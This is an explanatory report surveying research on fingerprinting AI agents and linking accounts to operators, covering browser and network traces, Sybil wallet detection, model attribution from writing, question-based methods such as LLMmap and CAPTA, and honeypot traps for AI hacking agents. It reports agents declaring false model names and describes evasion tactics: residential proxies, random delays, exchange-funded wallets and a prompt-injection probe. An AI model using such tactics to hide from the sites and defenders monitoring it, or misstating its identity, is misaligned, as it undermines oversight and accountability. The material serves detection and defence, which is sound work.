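Typing rhythm can help identify a person, but an agent's rhythm comes largely from its harness. Wang and colleagues found Skyvern's typing rule in its public source code, so agents running that version of Skyvern all type the same way, whoever operates them. Behaviour patterns also depend on the task. When the researchers trained the behaviour classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties brought it back above 0.93.

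Wang and colleagues then turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. These fully blocked only Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves, and the other six agents finished their tasks. FP-Agent recognised all seven, but it is a closed-set classifier that had trained on thousands of sessions from those same products, while Cloudflare's free controls had no such training. The comparison is good evidence that Cloudflare's controls rely heavily on bots identifying themselves, and weaker evidence that FP-Agent would do better on a public website.

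### Products and operators

The three studies agree that behaviour or browser properties identify products far better than network traces do:

| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1, including humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and network | 0.596 | – | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 0.857 | – |
| TLS handshake | 0.454 | 0.767 | – |
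| HTTP headers | – | 0.820 | – |
| Browser properties | 0.931 | – | 0.822 |
| Behaviour on the page | – | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Everything combined | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because each team tested different products and grouped the evidence differently. Kang and colleagues also had only 30 runs of each agent, and they trained their classifier on 29 of them before testing it on the last. Perfect accuracy here means that the classifier recognised another run from the same experiment. An agent installed on somebody else's computer could be harder to recognise.

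The classifiers mostly recognise the software around the model. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and still separated them perfectly. Their Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents used different models but produced nearly identical network traces. The handshake and header classifiers never identified Gemini correctly.

Kang and colleagues suggest that these three agents may share infrastructure, but that infrastructure may have been the researchers' own set-up. A computer-use model usually returns mouse and keyboard commands, which the customer's software carries out in a browser. The same kind of browser would leave the same traces whichever model the commands came from. Fayolle and colleagues tested ChatGPT Agent in OpenAI's own cloud browser, where the handshake alone identified it every time.

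None of these figures measures how well a method links accounts. In each study the research team operated every agent, so a perfect product classifier would split one operator's visits into six or seven groups. All 30 human visitors in Kang and colleagues' study used a laptop belonging to the researchers, to protect privacy, so a method that linked accounts by machine would have made the opposite error and treated them as one person.

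### Hosted services and rented addresses

Hosted agent services are the main source of false links. Such a service starts each customer's agent from the same browser image, a ready-made copy of the browser and its settings, often in the same data centre. The agents of two unrelated customers can therefore match on network, handshake, screen size, processor count and typing. These five matches amount to only one piece of evidence, because they all result from both customers using the same service. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would classify two agents running on identical systems as the same.

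A very large number of accounts can match without sharing an operator. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent always connected through a single network and had one handshake code. Wang and colleagues put its number of paying users at 50 million. ChatGPT Agent also signs its requests cryptographically, which is strong evidence that a request came from the product but doesn't help tell its customers apart.

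Rented addresses are the main reason sites miss links between accounts. A residential proxy service sends a customer's traffic through home internet connections, so each visit seems to come from a different household. The cloud version of Skyvern uses such a service by default. Fayolle and colleagues ordered about 200 visits from it, which arrived through 34 networks, and only 1% of the addresses looked like a data centre's. Visits from Browser Use's cloud version were similar, arriving through 35 networks. A site that linked accounts by address would have mistaken one research team for dozens of unrelated visitors.

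The browser image usually stays the same when the addresses change. Skyvern's cloud browsers, for instance, consistently reported 32 processor cores, and Skyvern was the only tool in the study that used Microsoft Edge. A site could therefore recognise Skyvern across all 34 networks, but it couldn't tell whether the visits came from one customer or 34, because the proxies hide the network addresses that might distinguish one customer from another.

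Paid stealth features don't always work. Browser Use's stealth mode connected directly from data-centre IP addresses, 98% of which a reputation service flagged as abusive.

### Registration records

Sign-up records, such as each account's email address and creation time, are usually private. The ERC-8004 agent registry makes its registrations public, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines 173,473 of them on three blockchains.

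On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents, or 48.3% of all agents on that chain, in batches of up to 182. Agents in the same batch share a registrant, but the registrant may not be the operator. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform for agents, received 6,975 agent identities on the Base chain and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Linking those agents by registration would produce thousands of false links if the addresses belong to different customers.

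Descriptions are just as ambiguous. Across the three chains, 98,702 agents had a usable description, but they used only 14,530 different texts. On BNB Smart Chain, 85.2% of the agents with descriptions used one of two templates, but ownership was spread widely, with the top 1% of wallets holding only 12.1% of agents. Thousands of people could have filled in the same form, or a few operators could have given each agent its own wallet.

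### Following the money

Payments can help decide between these explanations. A new wallet normally needs some of the chain's currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it the first coins. If one wallet funded 50 others, those 50 may have a common operator.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* applies this idea to the wallets that review agents. It traces each reviewer back to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. If A funded B and B funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. This method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base, though BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers.

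These percentages may include many false links. The rule leaves out funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges often pay out withdrawals from ordinary wallets, so two strangers who bought currency at the same exchange could have the same first funder. The evidence is better for the largest groups, which worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and tags.

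*ZAPs* (2026), a proposal for distributing crypto rewards, deals with this problem more directly. It first removes funders that have very many recipients and belong to exchanges or to bridges, which move money between blockchains (there were 39 such funders in one scan). It then measures how alike the remaining wallets in each group are, using the coefficient of variation that Li applied to posting times. A shared funder counts as strong evidence only if the wallets also behave more uniformly than independently owned wallets likely would.

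The timing of wallet activity can add to the funding evidence. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) studies airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to its past users, which rewards anyone who posed as many users. Its method records when each wallet made its first transaction, first received money for fees, took part in the airdrop and made its last transaction. It combines these times with the pattern of payments around the wallet. An operator can still weaken the funding evidence by sending money to each wallet in a separate withdrawal from an exchange.

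### Comparing wallets by compression

Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, propose a method that doesn't need a funding trail. It looks for wallets that seem to follow the same script. First it turns each wallet's history into a text, describing every transaction in three ways:

1. **Rhythm:** the time since the previous transaction, sorted into 16 ranges from "same block" to "more than 30 days".
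2. **Structure:** what happened when the transaction ran, including how many internal calls it made, how deeply they were nested and whether any failed.
3. **Intent:** which function the wallet called. The 100 most common functions have their own symbols, and the rest share one.

The method then uses gzip, a standard compression program, to measure how much two texts have in common. Gzip saves space by replacing repeated passages with short references. If two wallets follow the same script, the second text repeats much of the first, and the two together take up little more space than one. The normalized compression distance (NCD) expresses this as a number:

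NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is x followed by y. Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If they share a script and xy compresses to 560 bytes, the distance is (560 − 400) / 500, or 0.32. If they have little in common and xy compresses to 880 bytes, the distance is 0.96.

Bartnicki and Chudziak tested this on samples of 900 wallets, split equally among Sybil wallets from the airdrop of Hop Protocol, a crypto project; ordinary users; and bots that profit from price differences. Transactions with some contracts reveal a wallet's class, so the main tests left them out, about a quarter of the total. Giving each wallet the class of its nearest neighbour was right about 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. XGBoost, a standard method that learns from labelled examples, was right about 80% of the time.

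Among the ten nearest neighbours of a Sybil wallet, 75% were also Sybils. Bartnicki and Chudziak also stress a recall of 0.922, which they interpret as the share of Sybil wallets with at least one other Sybil among their ten neighbours. On that definition the result is unimpressive, because a third of the sample were Sybils and ten wallets picked at random would include at least one about 98% of the time.

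A test for drift split each wallet's history in half and compared the later half of one with the earlier halves of the others. Accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 69.3% when both halves came from the later period. Scripts evidently change over time, but much of the pattern persists, at least within a single airdrop.

The results look even better in the camouflage test, where Bartnicki and Chudziak disguised the Sybil histories by shifting some transactions in time, swapping neighbouring ones and adding ordinary-looking ones. At the highest setting, which altered half of the transactions in each of these ways, the compression method still recognised 98.1% of the Sybils, while XGBoost recognised 81.6%.

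But both methods scored 100% before any disguise, far above their accuracy in the main tests. This could happen if the comparison set included the original version of each disguised wallet. The test would then show that a disguised wallet still resembles its original, which is much easier than matching it to its operator's other wallets. The disguises were also invented for the test, not taken from real Sybil campaigns.

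Another limitation is that the labels show which wallets were Sybils but not who ran them. If two rival airdrop hunters used the same script, the test would count a match between their wallets as a success. The method is therefore better suited to finding wallets that may share an operator than to showing that they do. Comparing every pair among 10,000 wallets would take about three hours on the study's laptop, but an investigator who starts from one suspicious wallet needs only 9,999 comparisons and can then check the closest matches for a common source of money.

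## Identifying the language model from what an account writes

An operator can give each account its own network address and wallet but may still use one model to write for all of them. Models produce recognisable patterns in their writing, which an investigator can look for in existing posts or elicit by asking the account questions.

### Where the habits come from

Language models write differently from one another largely because each company trains its models on different example answers. Before that step, the models train on similar material, mostly web text.

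In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained two models, Llama and Gemma, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. Before this training, a classifier could tell the two models' text apart 96.5% of the time. Afterwards, a new classifier was right only 59.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of a third model, Qwen, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier could then tell the copies' text apart 98.9% of the time.

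Many of the habits are small. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked leading models which model had written a text and collected their reasons for the correct answers. According to these explanations, GPT models hedge their claims and use many aphorisms. Claude models grant an opposing point before countering it and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models pile up adjectives and mix curly quotation marks with straight ones. A model's explanation may not be the real basis for its answer, but the different models asked described each company's style similarly.

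### How a passive classifier works

Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chat models and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. The classifier turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning, then scores each of the five models and picks the one with the highest score. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

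To find out which features mattered, they removed or scrambled parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on what was left:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 97.1 |
| Answer translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Answer paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9 |
| Formatting only (headings, bold text, lists) | 73.1 |
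| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 |
| First token (a word or part of one) | about 50 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |

Much of the difference between models is clearly in word choice, since word order hardly matters. Even a simple method that counted words and two-word phrases was right 85.5% of the time. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". The translation results show that the models also differ in what they include, since a Chinese translation contains none of the original English words.

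Each classifier was trained on the same kind of text it later had to identify. The 91.4% result for paraphrasing therefore means that paraphrased answers still contain enough information to separate the models, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary answers would recognise paraphrased ones.

This result is also early, since the five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) all date from 2024. They were also answering users' requests, whereas an agent posting on a forum has little reason to begin with "certainly" or "according to the text".

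### Newer models, personas and short posts

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, retested Sun and colleagues' method on five newer model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained the classifier on news, encyclopedia articles, abstracts and product reviews written by one version from each family, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. One test then used patent abstracts and forum questions, which the models were told to write as a patent specialist or a member of an online community. Another used texts by later versions from the same families.

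Ko and colleagues also built a method called ATLAS, which makes five slightly adjusted copies of an open model, each trained to predict text from one model family. For an unknown text, ATLAS measures the probability each copy gives to each token. The copy that predicted a token best scores 1 for it and the others score less, so a few very unusual words can't decide the result.

| Test | Sun and colleagues' method (%) | ATLAS (%) |
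|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same versions | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| New kinds of text, with a persona | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| Later versions of each model | 72.0 | 84.3 |
| Both changes | 65.3 | 74.3 |

Personas interfered surprisingly little with identifying the model, but each was only a single phrase naming a role. A detailed personality file, such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md, would be a much harder test.

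Model updates caused far more errors, and the errors were systematic. When both conditions changed, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini texts to Claude. Combining 50 short posts from one account will usually correct for scattered errors, but if the classifier attributes most of those posts to the same wrong model, adding more will only make the wrong answer seem more certain.

Investigators may often need to combine posts, because Ko and colleagues tested only texts of roughly 90 to 220 words. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising until the classifier could read about 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 English words. They reached 50% accuracy from a single token, but that token was the opening of a chat answer, where models are especially predictable, so the result is weaker evidence that very short posts can be attributed. A ten-word comment under somebody else's post could be much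 harder, and neither study tested one.

### Families and versions

An exact model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, is far harder to identify from writing alone than a model family, such as Claude. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked five leading models to identify the source of each text without a list of candidates. The best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 59.9% of the texts, the right family for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%.

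Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35.1% of texts by the other eight companies' models. A detector that learned about models from its training data can hardly name one released later, and Fable 5.2 tended to answer with an older version from the right company. It named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three oldest models, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

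Differences in training data may explain why the result for the big three was near-perfect while Ko and colleagues had trouble with new Gemini versions. ATLAS was trained on only one version per family, whereas Fable 5.2's training data probably included text from many. This suggests that a family's writing has traits that persist across versions, and that a classifier needs examples from several versions to learn them.

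### Asking questions: LLMmap

If an account replies to messages, an investigator can choose what it writes about. Asking it which model it runs on is unreliable. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each and got the exact name in only 20 of 250 answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its name as GPT-4o-mini all ten times. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) explain in *LLMmap* that such mistakes usually come from training on another model's output. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

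LLMmap, the starting point for most later work, uses eight questions. Pasquini and colleagues wanted questions to which different models give different answers, while any one model answers much the same way under different system prompts. They started with about 50 candidates and searched for a combination that worked well together. Useful types include:

- questions about the model, such as "Who created you?", where even a false answer can be distinctive
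- harmful requests, because models refuse in different words
- ethical questions with a predictable answer, such as whether racism is wrong
- greetings that mix several languages, because models differ in which language they reply in

To compare the answers, a trained matcher turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, then uses a small neural network to combine the eight lists into one signature. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on 42 model versions, each under 75 configurations with different system prompts and settings, and tested it on configurations left out of the training. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three.

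Those are closed-set results. Another version of LLMmap stores signatures in a database and finds the nearest one, so an investigator can add a new model without retraining the network. It was 91% accurate for models the network had trained on and 81.2% accurate for models added later.

LLMmap did much worse in a newer test. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, tested it on 27 candidate models with 18 system prompts, many several times longer than those taken from LLMmap's own tests. It ranked the right model first only 36.6% of the time. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they gave LLMmap reference answers collected under only one general system prompt. With references from many system prompts and only 12 candidates, its accuracy rose to 57.4%, still far below the original result.

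LLMmap's questions are also conspicuous. One common security filter flagged three of the eight as attempted attacks, and another flagged four. An agent whose operator uses such a filter might never receive the flagged questions.

### Multiple-choice questions: CAPTA

CAPTA uses multiple-choice questions instead of written answers. Yan and colleagues designed it so that websites and online services can identify the model behind a visiting agent. The service presents the questions as if they were a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep bots out, and the agent answers them to continue its task.

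The questions ask for a preference, because capable models would all find the correct answer if there were one. Small changes in wording matter a lot. When Yan and colleagues asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, four models chose the lion in all 20 trials. When they asked the models to choose one African animal, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe, Claude Sonnet 5 usually chose the elephant, and Gemini 3.7 Flash usually chose the zebra.

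The method has four steps:

1. Language models write candidate questions (275 in the study), and seven models list possible answers to each. CAPTA keeps the 30 questions for which the lists overlap least.
2. Another model removes options one or a few at a time and keeps the changes that make the seven models easier to tell apart. In a question about board-game tokens, for example, four models all chose the meeple, a small wooden figure. With the meeple gone, they chose four different tokens.
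3. CAPTA asks every candidate model each question about 50 times and records how often it picks each option. The resulting table is the model's fingerprint.
4. When an unknown agent answers, CAPTA computes how probable those answers would be for each model and picks the model with the highest total.

The probability in step 4 comes from the frequency table, with one adjustment:

probability = (times the model chose the option + 1) / (number of trials + number of options)

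Without the added 1, an option that a model never chose in the trials would have probability zero, and one such answer would rule that model out. Multiplying the probabilities for all the answers gives the likelihood of the whole set. CAPTA adds their logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking and avoids extremely small numbers.

This example uses two models and three questions. The counts are real, from 20 trials per question, but the agent's answers are invented. The animal and token questions have six options each, and the rainbow colour question is assumed to have seven.

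| Agent's answer | GPT-5.6-Luna: count | Probability | Log | Claude Sonnet 5: count | Probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 20 | 0.81 | −0.21 | 2 | 0.12 | −2.16 |
| Thimble | 0 | 0.04 | −3.26 | 20 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| Blue | 20 | 0.78 | −0.25 | 20 | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| **Total** | | | **−3.72** | | | **−2.62** |

Claude Sonnet 5's total is higher by 1.10. Since e to the power of 1.10 is about 3, these answers are about three times as probable from Claude as from GPT. "Blue" does not affect the difference because both models always choose it. If the agent had picked the elephant instead of the giraffe, the answers would have been about 400 times as probable from Claude. Adding the logarithms assumes that the answers are independent, so if one answer influences the next, the total overstates the evidence.

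CAPTA picked the correct model from 25 candidates 91.7% of the time with five questions and 99.0% with ten. It can also distinguish versions of the same model, which is rarely possible from writing style, although closely related models require more questions. With ten questions, it mistook Grok-4.5 for Grok-4.6 in 6.0% of trials, and it needed 21 questions to reach 99% accuracy for every model.

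Yan and colleagues then tested seven of the models inside four real harnesses. Accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. The weakest combination was Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1% with ten answers. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which Yan and colleagues suspect changed the model's choices. The task can also affect choices. MiniMax-M3 most often chose dinosaurs for a museum exhibit, but nearly always chose something related to space while it was looking up flights. The study didn't vary agents' personality files, which could easily affect a preference for animals or colours.

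CAPTA suits whoever runs a service that agents have to use. Moltbook's agents already fetch instructions from its server, so the platform could include a few questions at each check-in. An outside researcher could only post the questions and hope for replies.

### Starting from the account's own answer: AdaptPrint

AdaptPrint identifies a model through ordinary conversation and is meant to work despite long system prompts. LLMmap compares an account's answers with answers collected in advance under different instructions. AdaptPrint instead uses the account's own answer as part of the test, on the theory that a model is more likely to reproduce text that resembles its own.

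It first has a language model write a question that fits the account's usual subject and has a fairly stable answer. After the account replies, AdaptPrint makes three comparisons with each candidate model:

1. The candidate answers the same question.
2. The candidate receives the beginning of the account's reply and continues it, and AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the account really wrote next. It does this from three starting points and keeps the best two scores.
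3. The account and the candidate both answer a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange in view.

Each comparison averages two scores, one for similarity of meaning and one for shared short phrases. The second is the Jaccard similarity used earlier for posting times, applied to sequences of words. AdaptPrint then adds up the results and ranks the candidates.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and among the top five in 92.1% when it started from three different questions. ZeroPrint, the best of the older methods they tried, ranked it first in 48.1%. AdaptPrint's accuracy was between 56.0% and 65.7% with only one starting question, so it depends heavily on a longer conversation.

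The investigator would send the account six messages, three starting questions and a follow-up to each. These would attract little attention on a forum because they are all on the account's usual subject. The second comparison needs only text the account has already written, so an investigator could in principle apply it to old posts. Li and colleagues didn't try this, and it would probably work only on fairly long posts.

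### Mixed, modified and missing models

All of these methods can fail even when nobody is trying to hide anything. One common reason is that more than one model may write for the same account. A harness may send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or have one model draft a post and another edit it. AdaptPrint assumes that the model stays the same throughout a conversation, and Li and colleagues name switching between models as a limitation they haven't tested.

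Switching between models can even cause an account to be attributed to a model it never used. Suppose model A always answers red, model B always answers blue, and model C chooses each half the time. An account that alternates between A and B will look most like C.

Human involvement also makes the model harder to identify. In a test with seven small open models, Ko and colleagues included human-written texts that a model had revised or continued. ATLAS identified the model in 41.9% of these texts, and Sun and colleagues' method did so in 28.6%.

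Fine-tuned variants are also hard to identify because they fall between a known model and a new one. LLMmap did worst on Llama-3-70B, which it often confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace 22 models to their parent models, and LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five. AdaptPrint found the parent in eight of 12 trials, but those trials involved just two fine-tuned models under different settings. Finding the parent identifies only a family of models, which may include thousands of variants.

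Classifiers make their most serious errors when the real model isn't on their list of candidates. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of its answers to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues found that a version of ATLAS that could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini attributed 85.2% of texts by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, to Claude. They had added a check to reject texts that fit none of the three families, but it rejected only 0.1% of Kimi's. Fable 5.2, which had no fixed list, identified Kimi's maker for 77% of K2.6 texts.

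A longer list doesn't always help, because some new models write like older ones. Desai and colleagues found that the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, the next release, to Claude. The researchers noticed the same dry wit in both. Anthropic has accused Kimi's maker of training on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. An account that seems to run on Claude may therefore be running on Kimi.

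CAPTA can label a model as unknown when even the best match is poor, but a stricter cutoff also makes it identify fewer known models correctly. Yan and colleagues tested it with 20 known models and five unknown ones, using all 30 questions. With a cutoff meant to reject only 1% of known models by mistake, CAPTA labelled 79.7% of the unknown ones as unknown and misidentified the rest as known models. With a cutoff meant to reject 10%, it labelled 94.5% of the unknown ones as unknown but correctly identified only 89.8% of the known ones.

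## Identifying the model and its software from what an agent does

Many agents write little that an outsider can read. They browse websites, buy things, edit code or run commands on a server, and an investigator may have only a log of those actions. The log can be enough to identify the underlying model and sometimes the harness.

### Clicks, scrolls and pauses

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website could identify the model behind a visiting agent from the agent's behaviour on the page. Fourteen models each tried to answer 600 questions using Wikipedia and to find 450 products on Amazon. The tasks came from four benchmarks. All the agents used Midscene.js, an open-source harness that sends the model a screenshot and carries out the click or keystroke the model chooses. A script logged every click, scroll, key press and page change to the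 millisecond.

The researchers summarised each session in 41 numbers, including:

- the time before the first action, the average gap between actions and how much the gaps varied
- how widely the clicks were scattered across the screen, and how many landed on links
- how far down the page the agent scrolled, and how often it reversed direction
- how often it went back to an earlier page
- the share of key presses that were Enter, Tab, arrows and the like instead of ordinary text

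They trained XGBoost, which Bartnicki and Chudziak also tried on wallets, and tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. Guessing would give an F1 of about 0.07.

| Benchmark | Site | Average F1 | Easiest model | Hardest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 0.79 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.96 | Qwen3.5-9B, 0.64 |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 0.75 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.97 | Gemini 3 Flash, 0.53 |
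| WebShop | Amazon | 0.74 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.93 | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 0.45 |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 0.73 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.88 | Gemma-4-26B, 0.58 |

The study's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model on one benchmark, so the averages are a better guide. The average was about 0.97 with only two candidate models, and it fell steadily as the researchers added more.

Agents are much harder to identify from a short visit than from a long one. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50, 0.72 after 100 and 0.75 for whole sessions. An event can be a single key press, so an agent that types a few searches could produce 100 events quickly. An agent that posts through an API, as Moltbook's agents do, produces no clicks or scrolls.

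### What the pauses measure

Timing was the most useful evidence. Two of the three most important features were how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. But most of a pause is the time the model takes to respond, which depends on the server as well as the model. The researchers ran nine of the models on their own hardware and reached the other five through outside services, so some of the timing differences may come from the servers.

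A partial check used three open models, each running under two serving programs. A classifier trained on sessions from one program and tested on the other scored 0.83 to 0.84, while one trained on both scored 0.94 to 0.97. The serving program therefore affects the results somewhat, but the model is still recognisable. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not vary the graphics processors or the server's location. Many companies rent out the same open models at different speeds, so timing could identify models less reliably on a public website.

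An operator can also change the timing on purpose. When the researchers added random delays between actions, the original classifier's score fell sharply. A classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss by relying more on where the agents clicked and which keys they pressed. The delays therefore protect an agent mainly from sites that haven't collected delayed sessions to train on.

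Instructions had much the same effect. When the researchers told four models to follow a fixed shopping procedure, such as making one short search and then checking the results in order, the original classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining raised it to 0.96, so the models evidently still differed in how they carried out the procedure.

### New tasks, sites and harnesses

The fingerprints turned out to be quite specific to the conditions in which the researchers collected them:

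| Training sessions | Test sessions | Models | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Wikipedia benchmark | The same benchmark | 14 | 0.75–0.79 |
| One Wikipedia benchmark | The other Wikipedia benchmark | 14 | 0.41–0.50 |
| Both Wikipedia benchmarks | Either one | 14 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Wikipedia | Amazon | 14 | 0.30 |
| Amazon | Wikipedia | 14 | 0.26 |
| One harness | The same harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 |
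| One harness | The other harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Both harnesses | Either one | 6 | 0.74–0.81 |

Guessing among six models would score about 0.17, so a classifier trained on Midscene.js was useless for agents running in Browser Use, and vice versa. The harness determines which actions are available and what the model sees. For instance, Midscene.js provides only screenshots, while Browser Use also provides the page's text. A site would therefore need example sessions from every harness it expects to encounter.

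Qwen3.5-27B was one of the easiest models to recognise within each Wikipedia benchmark, with scores of 0.91 and 0.97, but its score fell to 0.02 or less when the classifier was trained on either benchmark and tested on the other. A stable habit should carry over between two sets of questions about the same website. Something about how the researchers ran the model, such as the load on their server, may have changed between benchmarks. If so, its high scores partly reflect the conditions of each run rather than the model's behaviour.

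Unknown models were difficult to detect. The researchers left one model at a time out of the training data and measured how well the classifier could separate its sessions from those of the other 13. Most AUCs were above 0.60, and the best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was nearly always recognised when it was included in training, but when it was left out, its AUC was between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four benchmarks. An AUC below 0.5 means that the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more like a known model's than the known models' own sessions.

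All of these tests assume that the site has already separated agents from people. FP-Agent's typing and mouse signals could help with this step, but Lugoloobi and colleagues included no human visitors.

### Shell commands and code changes

Agents that work in a terminal leave a record of commands instead of clicks. Trace, a system that Ediga and Chattopadhyay published in 2026, identifies the model family behind a hacking agent from the commands it runs on a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trace named the right family in 98% of sessions.

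This was an easy setting. The only candidates were seven models, each from a different family, so Trace never had to recognise a family from an unfamiliar version. All the sessions came from a single hacking exercise, and the training and test sessions were of the same kind, so Trace could succeed by learning how those seven models approach that exercise. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, switching to another set of questions about the same site cut the average score by more than a third.

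Agents that write software leave a more public record. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, studied 33,580 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Developers often submit an agent's work under their own names, so the account doesn't show which agent wrote the code. A classifier identified which of five products (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code) had done the work, with an F1 of 0.97, using 41 features of the code, the commit messages and the structure of the request. Multiline commit messages were one of the strongest signs of Codex.

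Identifying the product may not identify the model, because Cursor and Copilot let users choose among models from several companies, and a commit message's format may come from the product's instructions. Kang and colleagues faced the same difficulty with browsing agents and treated each commercial product as a bundle of agent and model.

The order in which an agent works can also be distinctive. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared the procedures of ten agents and found them distinctive enough to identify the agents. Similar models had similar procedures, and so did models related by distillation, in which one model trains on the output of another, its teacher. An investigator could therefore mistake a distilled model for its teacher, much as the best detectors attributed Kimi K3's writing to Claude.

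### Traps that require a name

Pasquini and colleagues wanted to identify both the model and the harness behind a cyberattack from what reaches the attacked computer. In one real campaign, the security team Unit 42 identified DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, from logs and settings files that the attacker had exposed by mistake. Most defenders won't have access to such files.

Pasquini and colleagues use honeypots that imitate services holding something an attacker wants, such as login keys, and release it only after the agent completes some paperwork. They call the method passive because the defender can't send prompts to the model. But the defender does set up a situation that draws out a response, so the method is closer to an active one.

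One trap imitates a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. To open a connection, the agent must state which model it runs on. It must then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change it is requesting. Another trap uses A2A, a standard for communication between agents, and requests similar documents. A third imitates a remote-login (SSH) server and prompts for the model's name but no prose.

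Across the three traps, 7,854 of the agents' 16,925 declarations gave a false model name. Most of the false names were retired models, vendor names or placeholders such as the letter x. Agents running 13 of the 15 models in the study claimed at least once to be the same 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The agents rarely named another of the 15 models, so a simple rule could filter out most of the wrong names. The rule takes the first name that has the right format and isn't on a list of placeholders and commonly borrowed names. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six retired names before its own, and the rule correctly picked the seventh. The first name an agent gave was right in 76% of runs, while the rule was right in 89%. The rule's main drawback is that it can't identify an agent that runs on one of the listed models.

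An accuracy of 89% is surprising, because models rarely gave their exact name when Yan and colleagues asked them directly. The harness may explain the difference. Many of the correct declarations were in the format OpenRouter uses to direct requests to a model, and an agent could find such a name in its own settings. A model with no harness must rely on its training data, which often contains the names of older models.

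The wording of the request matters too. In a smaller test, five models attacked either the MCP trap or a similar server containing a prompt injection, a planted instruction telling the agent to report its model. The MCP trap obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injection in none of 30. Every agent that encountered the injection recognised it as manipulation, and many warned that the server was a trap.

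### Comparing an agent's writing with templates

When an agent gives no usable name, the method falls back on its writing. This could be done with a large trained classifier, but Pasquini and colleagues found that nothing they tried worked better than a simple comparison:

1. Collect the free text that the agent wrote in the trap, leaving out names, codes and fixed protocol fields.
2. Count the character n-grams in each text. These are sequences of two to five characters within a word, so "log" contains "lo", "og" and "log".
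3. Give more weight to sequences that appear in few texts, then average the results into one long list of numbers, the agent's fingerprint.
4. Do the same for attacks by each known model. The average for a model is its template.
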